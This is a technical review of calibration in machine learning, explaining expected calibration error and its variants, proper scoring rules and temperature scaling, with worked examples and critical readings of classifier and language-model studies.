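# Temperature scaling and expected calibration error, from classifiers to language models

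## Calibration, classifiers and language models

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Someone who assigns a probability of 80% to each of many predictions is well calibrated if about 80% of them come true. The same idea applies to a computer model that attaches probabilities to its answers. Machine learning has two standard tools for measuring and correcting miscalibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures it by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling corrects it by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number before they are converted to probabilities. Researchers developed both tools mainly for classifiers, programs that sort an image or a text into one of a fixed list of categories, and later applied them to language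 models, the systems behind chat assistants.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single forecast of 70% is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so one case cannot show that 70% was the right number. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a simple example of good calibration, in which seven of ten predictions, each made with confidence 0.7, are right.

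For a classifier with K classes, write ŷ for the class it picks, p̂ for the probability it assigns to that class (its confidence), and y for the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the inputs on which its confidence is p, a fraction p of its predictions are right. Calibration depends on the population of inputs as well as the model, so a model can be calibrated on trivia questions and badly miscalibrated on legal ones. No finite test can verify calibration exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Any practical measure therefore has to pool predictions with similar confidence.

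The definition covers only the class the model picks. Lane lists two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration checks the probabilities of each class separately, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. The difference matters when an unlikely class is the dangerous one. If a diagnostic model gives "benign" 95% and "malignant" 5%, calibration of the top class alone does not show that such 5% figures are reliable. The top-class version is still the most common, and "calibration" without a qualifier usually refers to it.

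### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated without high accuracy, as when it guesses coin flips with confidence 0.5.

Discrimination is a further property, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives it a concrete reading: the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC where it was while wrecking calibration. (Terminology varies here. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, keep "discrimination"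 for measures of yes-or-no decisions, such as precision and recall, and file AUROC under "ranking". Work on language models mostly uses "discrimination" for what AUROC measures.)

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right.

- Model A has confidence 0.60 on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Its AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half.
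- Model B has confidence 0.99 on each of its 60 right answers and 0.90 on each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, so a user who discards everything below 0.95 keeps all the right answers and no wrong ones. A user who takes the 0.90 at face value is wrong every time.

Examples like Model A go back decades. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described a weather forecaster who is well calibrated because he quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the same strategy defeats ECE, since constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero.

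Real language models fall between A and B, and their limited discrimination makes it hard to filter out errors without also losing correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUROC values for separating right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions and finds them clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a model with well-calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the correct ones. Good calibration is therefore useful, but users can't rely on it alone to identify which answers are wrong.

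### Proper losses

A loss, which statisticians call a scoring rule, is a penalty computed from a forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) writes the condition for a proper loss as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S is the expected penalty, P is the reported distribution and Q is the true one.

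Two strictly proper losses, the Brier score and log loss, recur throughout the subject. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Log loss is −log of the probability forecast for the actual outcome. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer at confidence 0.90 has a loss of 2.3, one at 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, and there is no upper limit.

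The Brier score is proper because its expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability p equals the event's true probability q. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so the penalty falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. For log loss the slope is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero at the same point. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. When q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30, so a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating.

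Exaggeration of this kind was the original worry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of grading forecasters at the U.S. Weather Bureau that would not tempt them into "playing the system". His example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who put the chance of rain at 0.3 every time. (His version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here.)

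*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classes accuracy as a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. When it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 51% chance scores the same as one who gave it 99%. Optimising for accuracy therefore rewards a model only for ranking the right class first, whatever probability it assigns.

A proper loss also measures more than calibration, a point on which Prati and Johari insist. They restate a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

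Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right overall. Resolution is the spread of success rates across confidence levels. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and success rate, so lower is better, despite the name. Model A's Brier score is 0.24 − 0 + 0 = 0.24, and Model B's is 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.324 = 0.324. Model A scores better, but Model B is plainly the one to keep, because replacing its 0.99 with 1 and its 0.90 with 0 brings its score down to zero, while no relabelling of A's single value can improve A's score. Comparing two models by Brier score or log loss can therefore mislead anyone who wants to know about calibration alone.

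Minimising a proper loss over every possible forecast recovers the true probabilities, but no trained network reaches that minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) identifies a weaker condition that is enough for calibration: no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would noticeably lower its loss on new data.

### From logits to next tokens

A neural-network classifier ends in K raw scores, one per class, called logits. They can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

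pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to each changes nothing. Stretching the gaps changes confidence but leaves the order alone: doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.87, and the model picks the same class as before.

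A language model has the same final layer. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The model is therefore a classifier with a very large K, where the input is the preceding text and the correct label is the token that came next. To write a reply, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

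Pretraining produces a base model by minimising the average log loss of the next token over an enormous body of text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the ideal base model would give each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) treat it as known that language models produce calibrated token-level probabilities. These probabilities are about text, not directly about truth, so if most writers repeat a mistake, a calibrated model will give the mistake a higher probability than the correct version.

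Developers then train the base model further to follow requests, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Supervised instruction tuning keeps the log loss but applies it to different text, so the model learns to predict the tokens of example replies to example requests. The loss is still proper, but it now rewards the model for matching the way those replies are written.

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model marks one of two replies as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the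 starting model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of a judge to score the model's attempts at, say, mathematics or programming problems. Training then makes successful attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so, like accuracy, it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

### Where the tools come from

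Meteorologists were checking forecast probabilities against outcomes long before anyone did so for neural networks. Brier's 1950 paper includes a table of 85 rain forecasts grouped by stated probability. In the top group, from 80% to 100%, it rained only about half the time, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. In machine learning, Platt's *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999) made a similar adjustment for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw outputs are not probabilities, by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts those outputs into probabilities. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that newer, deeper networks were no longer well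 calibrated, and proposed temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt's method, to correct this. Lane credits that paper with the surge of interest that followed, in which roughly ten new calibration metrics appeared each year, and counts 82 major ones.

Calibration matters for safety mostly because it helps determine when a system should hand over a decision. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train honest AI systems, which they argued must first be able to recognise what they do and do not know. They count calibration as one part of honesty.

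All of this assumes, as Brier specified at the start, that the possible outcomes are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one occurs and the probabilities sum to one. An image classifier meets this condition by construction, and its calibration can be checked on labelled examples. A language model meets it for the next token, and can meet it for whole answers when a question lists lettered options. Without such a list, the same answer can be written as different strings of tokens, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Because of this ambiguity, Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibrated responses unless the model sees the options first. Which parts of the classifier setting do expected calibration error and temperature scaling depend on, and what can replace them when a model answers in its own words?

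## Expected calibration error and its variants

Guo and colleagues credit expected calibration error (ECE) to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. Later studies of language models mostly repeat the formula from Guo's paper.

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. Among n predictions, let Bₘ be the set whose confidence falls in bin m and |Bₘ| the size of that set. Let acc(Bₘ) be the share of these predictions that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Then

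ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

ECE is the sum of the absolute gaps between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Zero is the best score. Some papers report ECE as a fraction and others as a percentage, so 0.10 and 10% are the same result. Taking the absolute value removes the sign of each gap, so ECE alone cannot be used to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

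A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. It shows the sign of the gap between accuracy and confidence, which ECE discards. Bars below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and bars above it mean underconfidence. The basic diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, and a large gap may rest on a handful of cases, so authors often print a histogram of confidence next to it.

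Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9 and 80% are right. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6 and 70% are right. If each group has its own bin, both gaps are 0.10 and

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

If all 100 answers go in one bin, average confidence is 0.75, accuracy is 75%, and ECE is 0. The model is as miscalibrated as before, but its overconfidence on the first group cancels its underconfidence on the second. With two bins, ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. Bins of equal width meet at 0.5, so both groups land in the upper one and ECE is 0 again. Bins of 50 predictions each separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.10.

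### Bins, sample size and noise

Equal-width bins suit language models poorly. On a four-option question, the most probable option has a probability of at least 0.25, so the lowest two of ten bins stay empty. An overconfident model may put most of its predictions in the last bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, where they are all averaged together. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they give finer resolution where predictions are crowded. But they are very wide where predictions are sparse, and opposite errors can cancel inside a wide bin.

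On a fixed set of predictions, splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it. With a single bin, ECE is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. With a separate bin for every prediction, it is the average of |p − y|, the absolute error, which is not a proper loss. A perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.7 on every prediction would then have an ECE of 0.42.

Noise makes ECE too high in general, not only at that second extreme. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.7 in one bin, 70 are right on average, but the count typically differs from 70 by four or five. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between accuracy and confidence, so a deviation in either direction adds error. The expected gap is about 0.037 for this bin, 0.012 for a bin of 1,000 predictions and 0.11 for a bin of ten. On a test of 1,000 questions with ten equal-count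 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of around 0.03.

Published ECEs can be close to this floor. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Of the 18 accuracies in their main table, 15 are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests they used 285 questions, five per subject. If so, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05, and the ECEs between 0.04 and 0.07 they report for five of the six base models may be mostly noise. The much larger ECEs for their instruction-tuned models are not in doubt.

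Too few bins hide real errors and too many add spurious ones, so the best number lies in between, and it grows slowly, as the cube root of the number of test samples, n. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) summarise the theory behind this, by Futami and Fujisawa, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. The error of the binned estimate shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples. For the 3,000 samples that Xiao and colleagues cite, the cube root is about 14. They doubt that this is the right number of bins in practice, because the theory also contains a constant for how sharply the network's output can change with its input, and nobody knows that constant well for transformers.

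They nevertheless repeated their evaluation with 14 bins instead of ten, at a reviewer's suggestion. Most results for the top answer changed by 0.03 or less, but one fell from 0.116 to 0.027 with the same model and repair method. That drop is surprisingly large for a change of bin borders, and something else may have differed between the two runs. Either way, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods deserves little weight without an estimate of its uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues estimate this uncertainty for some of their comparisons by drawing 1,000 resamples of the data and recomputing the difference in ECE each time. Resampling measures the spread of an estimate but does not remove the upward bias from noise.

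### Squared, worst-case and smooth versions

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues report it alongside ECE and consider it better founded in theory, though less common. One reason is that its square, with each bin weighted by its size, is the reliability term in the decomposition of the Brier score. Squaring also makes large gaps count for more. Model B, with 60 right answers at confidence 0.99 and 40 wrong ones at 0.90, has gaps of 0.01 and 0.90, so its ECE is 0.37 and its RMS error is 0.57.

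Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.90 for that model. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It is also the variant most sensitive to noise, since one nearly empty bin can determine the result.

All the binned versions can also change sharply when confidences barely move. Suppose a model has confidence 0.501 on 50 right answers and 0.499 on 50 wrong ones. With a bin border at 0.5, each group has its own bin and a gap of 0.499, so ECE is 0.499. If every confidence moves to 0.500, a change of 0.001, ECE falls to zero. The first score is correct, because no answer at confidence 0.499 was right, but a measure that can change this much after such a small shift is hard to interpret.

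Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a sliding average. Each prediction's error is 1 minus its confidence if it is right, and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. The method spreads this error over neighbouring confidence values with bell-shaped weights, adds up the contributions at each point, takes the absolute value and integrates over the range of confidence values. In the example, the positive and negative errors occur at almost the same confidence, so they nearly cancel. With a bandwidth (the width of the bell) of 0.05, smooth ECE is below 0.01.

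The bandwidth is still a choice. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, fix it at 0.05 instead of using the automatic setting, so that their results resemble a binned ECE with bins 0.05 wide. They give up some theoretical strength in exchange and state what remains:

d − σ ≤ smooth ECE ≤ (1 + 1/σ) × d.

Here σ is the bandwidth and d is the distance to calibration, roughly how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. With σ = 0.05, a smooth ECE of 0.10 implies a distance of at most 0.15 and at least about 0.005. The upper bound is useful, but the lower bound is too small to establish serious miscalibration by itself.

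### Top answer, all options and classes

A model assigns four probabilities to a four-option question, and studies differ in how many of them they evaluate. Top-answer ECE uses only the most probable option for each question. All-options ECE uses all four, and compares each option's probability with how often options given similar probabilities are correct. Class-wise ECE computes a separate error for each option letter and averages the four results.

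The same model gets different scores from these versions. Let its confidence be c, its accuracy a, and the gap between them g = |c − a|. Assume that the model spreads the remaining probability evenly, so each of the other three options has (1 − c)/3. When the top answer is wrong, one of those three is right, so each of them is right in a share (1 − a)/3 of questions on average. The gap for each is

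|(1 − c)/3 − (1 − a)/3| = g/3.

Averaging over all four options gives

(g + 3 × g/3) / 4 = g/2.

If a model answers four-option questions with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 70%, its top-answer ECE is 0.20. The other three options each have a probability of 0.033 and are right 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067, so all-options ECE is (0.20 + 3 × 0.067)/4 = 0.10. With K options and a top-answer gap of g, all-options ECE is 2g/K. The two measures are therefore equal on yes-or-no questions, while on ten-option questions all-options ECE is a fifth of top-answer ECE.

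The factor of two is a fair guide for real models, although they do not spread the remainder evenly. Xiao and colleagues report both top-answer and class-wise ECE for four preference-trained models. For a version of Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, top-answer ECE is 0.195 and class-wise ECE is 0.095. Across all four models, class-wise ECE is between 45% and 69% of top-answer ECE. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from all options but compute ECE from the top answer alone, to match the usual practice, and note that this makes ECE larger. Their charts and ECE values therefore describe different sets of predictions.

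In multiple-choice tests, class-wise ECE can expose a model's bias towards particular answer letters. If the model gives A too much probability and D too little, the two errors can cancel when all the options are pooled, but calculating ECE separately for A and D shows both. Because the letters only mark each option's position, class-wise ECE here tests how the model handles the format more than what it knows.

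Class-wise calibration does not in general imply calibration of the top answer, although Xiao and colleagues write that it does. Suppose a model often gives the letter B a probability of 0.4. In those cases, B is right 30% of the time when it is the model's first choice and 50% of the time when another letter has a higher probability. If the two cases are equally common, B is right 40% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated by the class-wise measure. But a user who sees only first choices gets answers at confidence 0.4 that are right 30% of the time. The remaining probabilities can be arranged so that every letter passes the class-wise test.

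### What a low ECE leaves out

A model can get an ECE of zero by always reporting a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. For example, a model that gives every option 25% gets a perfect ECE on a four-option test where each letter is right equally often. Training can produce such a model. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on a calibration penalty alone, with no term for getting answers right. Olmo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ended with an ECE of 0.003 and an accuracy of 28%. The same model fine-tuned without the penalty had a worse ECE, 0.100, but an accuracy of 88%.

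At the other extreme, a model that is always certain gives every prediction confidence 1. Its predictions all fall in one bin, so its ECE is exactly 1 minus its accuracy. One minus accuracy is also an upper limit on ECE for any model that is overconfident in every bin. The gaps in such a model all have the same sign, so its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and average confidence cannot exceed 1.

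An overconfident model's ECE can be at most 0.40 at 60% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. It therefore has to shrink as the model approaches perfect accuracy on a benchmark, whether or not its confidence becomes more informative. Nakkiran and colleagues draw this limit on their plots of calibration error against accuracy. Among overconfident models, they find little relationship between the two beyond what the limit imposes.

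Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, prompted in its chat format, show how this can mislead. ECE falls from 0.167 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which looks like better calibration, but the limit also falls, from 0.31 to 0.21, because accuracy rises from 69% to 79%. ECE is 54% of the limit for the smaller model and 53% for the larger one. Dividing ECE by 1 minus accuracy is a simple correction when comparing overconfident models of different ability. It doesn't work for underconfident models because the limit does not apply to them. For example, a model that is always right at confidence 0.3 has an ECE of 0.7, even though 1 minus its accuracy is 0.

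These cases are a reason to report other measures alongside ECE. AUROC is 0.5 for both the guesser and the always-certain model, since neither is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Proper scores also penalize a lack of knowledge, and one of them, log loss, is infinite for a model that is certain and wrong even once. Kadavath and colleagues report the Brier score and AUROC when they ask models to judge their own answers, because they sometimes saw calibration and discrimination move in opposite directions.

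The proper score should cover all the options, however. Compare the guesser with a model that has confidence 0.6 on every question, spreads the rest evenly and gets 60% right. On top answers alone, the guesser has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.24, because it is easier to predict the success of an answer that is wrong three times in four than of one that is wrong two times in five. Averaged over all four options, the guesser still scores 0.19, but the other model does better, with 0.15. A top-answer Brier score measures only how well a model predicts whether its answer is right, so a less accurate model can get a better score.

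### Conventions in studies of language models

The main studies of language-model calibration differ on nearly every choice described above, and also on how they define confidence. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability of the chosen letter among all the tokens in the vocabulary, while most other work on option letters rescales the letter probabilities to sum to one. If a model assigns probability 0.30 to A, 0.10 to the other letters combined, and 0.60 to tokens that would begin some other kind of reply, its confidence in A is 0.30 by the first method and 0.75 by the second.

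| Study | Confidence | Answers that count | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Probability of the option letter | Top answer for ECE, all options for charts | 10, equal count |
| He and colleagues | Probability of the letter among all tokens | Top answer | 10, "equal-sized" (width or count not specified) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Letter probability, rescaled to the options | Top answer; class-wise as a separate figure | 10, equal width; 14 in a repeat |
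| Nakkiran and colleagues | Share of 50 sampled answers with the most common meaning | Most common meaning | None; smooth ECE, bandwidth 0.05 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, first experiment | Probability of the option letter | All options according to the text, top answer according to the numbers | 10, equal width |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, later experiments | The model's assessment of each option in turn | All options | ECE as in the first experiment |

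Nakkiran and colleagues estimate confidence from samples because their questions have no option letters. Sampling adds noise to the estimate. If the true probability of an answer with a given meaning is 0.7, the share of such answers among 50 samples will usually be between 0.57 and 0.83.

The results of the first experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are best read as top-answer ECE, and are comparable in that respect with those of Xiao and colleagues, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they use the probabilities of all four options. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, they report an ECE of 0.421 at an accuracy of 58.1%. At that accuracy, a model with complete certainty in every answer would have a top-answer ECE of 0.419. Counting all options would halve this to 0.209, so ordinary overconfidence cannot produce the published figure under the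 method they describe. The Brier score of 0.416 also fits the top answer. All six instruction-tuned models, in their chat format, have an ECE above the all-options value for a model that is always certain.

Their later experiments do count every option. They present the four options one at a time and prompt the model for its confidence that each is correct. The four confidences need not sum to one, so a model can assign high confidence to every option. Since exactly one option in four is correct, a model that always replied "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, whatever its accuracy on the ordinary version of the test. The highest ECE they report, 0.713, is close to that, and it is on a different scale from the 0.421 in the first experiment.

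## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training, without changing the classifier itself. The procedure of Guo and colleagues has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained model, so that its weights stay as they are.
2. Take labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the model's logits for each.
3. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, and apply softmax: pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).
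4. Choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples.
5. Use that T for all new inputs.

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. A larger T moves them towards 1/K each, where K is the number of classes, and a smaller T moves them towards 1 for the class with the largest logit and 0 for the others. For example, logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02 at T = 1. With T = 2.5 the logits become 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10.

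Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class, because if zₐ > z_b and T > 0, then zₐ/T > z_b/T, and softmax keeps the order of the logits. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

This guarantee covers the order of the classes for one input, but not the order of different inputs by confidence. Suppose one question has logits of 8, 7.5, 0 and 0, and another has 1.7, 0, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the model is more confident on the second question, 0.65 against 0.62. At T = 2.5 it is more confident on the first, 0.53 against 0.40, because the second question has three other classes that all gain probability. AUROC can therefore change slightly when there are more than two classes. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so the order of the inputs stays the same.

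The method also works without access to the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T.

### Fitting the temperature

Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 2 on every example, which gives a confidence of 0.88, but gets only 70% right. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the single confidence that minimizes it is 0.70, which requires a gap of 0.847. Temperature scaling divides the gap by T, so T = 2/0.847 = 2.36. On real data the gaps vary, and the fitted T is a compromise between them.

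The temperature that minimizes log loss is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the average log loss on held-out examples is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one of those examples wrong. At the minimum, this loss equals the average loss we would expect if the model's probabilities were true. An overconfident model has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, so fitting raises T until the two are equal. Guo and colleagues found the minimum in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

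If the model gets every held-out example right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T pushes the model's confidence in every prediction toward 1. This is most likely with a small sample, where a perfect score may be luck. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be at least 1, so that the fit can't raise confidence, or adding a mild penalty to the loss.

T can also be chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out examples, as Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) do in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*. They compared this rule with minimizing log loss on eight image classifiers. Log loss gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14, and their rule gave 1.16 and 2.28 for the models at those two extremes. ECE after scaling was never higher with their rule than with log loss, but it was at most half a percentage point lower.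 For the model with T = 2.14, ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with their rule.

All of these temperatures are above 1 because the models were overconfident. An underconfident model needs a T below 1. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average T of 0.62 for two networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. Scaling reduced their ECEs from about 0.07 to 0.02 or less.

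### Fitted temperature and sampling temperature

Language models can use the same formula to control how varied their text is, dividing the next-token logits by a sampling temperature before picking each token. A user or developer sets this temperature by hand, with higher values giving more varied text. They do this without using labelled examples or measuring accuracy, so a sampling temperature of 0.7 does not indicate how well the model is calibrated. Unlike temperature scaling in a classifier, changing the sampling temperature can change the model's answer, and therefore its accuracy.

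Even the effect on variety is less reliable for generated text than for a classifier. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising T always increases a classifier's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, unless all the classes are already equally likely. They give a counterexample for generated text with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second token is again almost a coin flip, and if it is 0, one value of the second token has probability 0.99. Lowering the temperature makes a first token of 1 more likely, so the second token is more often a near coin flip. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the entropy of the two-token text, though only slightly, from 1.08 to 1.05 (in natural-log units).

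### The 2017 experiments

For a two-class model with a single logit z, Platt scaling replaces the model's probability with

1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))),

where a and b are numbers fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling keeps one multiplier, 1/T, and drops b. Guo and colleagues also tested two more flexible extensions of Platt scaling. Vector scaling gives every class its own multiplier and its own added constant. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus a constant.

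They tried these methods on 19 combinations of model and dataset, 15 for images and four for text. The image datasets ranged from photographs of house numbers, with ten classes, to ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. The text models sorted news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Before correction, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was typically between 4% and 10%. One of the worst cases was ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

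| Correction | Fitted numbers | ECE | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 27.82% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 38.77% |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it can always do at least as well on the data used for fitting. It failed on new images because it had 10,100 parameters to fit on only 5,000 held-out images. On ImageNet, where it would need about a million parameters, the fit did not converge. Vector scaling overfitted much less, and its multipliers came out nearly equal, so it was almost the same as dividing by a single T. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially low-dimensional.

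Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for ten of the 15 image models, so "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" overstates its results when it says the method outperformed all others on the vision tasks. For the other five models, vector scaling or a form of binning was best, by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Histogram binning can raise the error rate even while lowering ECE. It replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, separately for each class, and this can change the predicted class. It reduced ResNet-110's ECE to 2.66% but raised its error rate to 34.78%.

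Guo and colleagues suggest that one number is enough because networks overfit log loss while their accuracy is still improving. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further by making its logits larger. That also raises its confidence on new images, including the ones it gets wrong. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the log loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The best T rose throughout training. If the main fault is that all the logits have grown too large, dividing them by a constant is the natural fix.

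The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. Guo and colleagues found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they do not claim to have established the cause. Clarté and colleagues point to theoretical work in which simple regression models are overconfident even when they have fewer parameters than training examples, so excess capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

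### Conditions for temperature scaling

Temperature scaling depends on a fixed set of classes, labelled data that resemble the inputs the model will receive, and a calibration error that is mostly the same across inputs.

The class set matters because softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes. With ten classes, the top one has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever T is. If the correct class is not on the list, every prediction is wrong and the right confidence is zero, which no temperature can produce. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on images of letters. Most of the calibration and uncertainty methods they compared still gave high confidence.

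The data requirement can go unmet even when the classes stay the same. Ovadia and colleagues fitted T on clean images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and tested it on 80 kinds of corruption, such as blur at five intensities. Scaling still reduced the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but in the worst quarter of cases ECE was at least 0.180 after scaling. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks was more robust, with a median ECE of 0.037 and an ECE of at least 0.110 in the worst quarter, but it took ten times as much computation.

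In the same study, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements. The researchers simulated change over time by randomly replacing some of the input categories. Median ECE was 0.113 with scaling and 0.097 without it.

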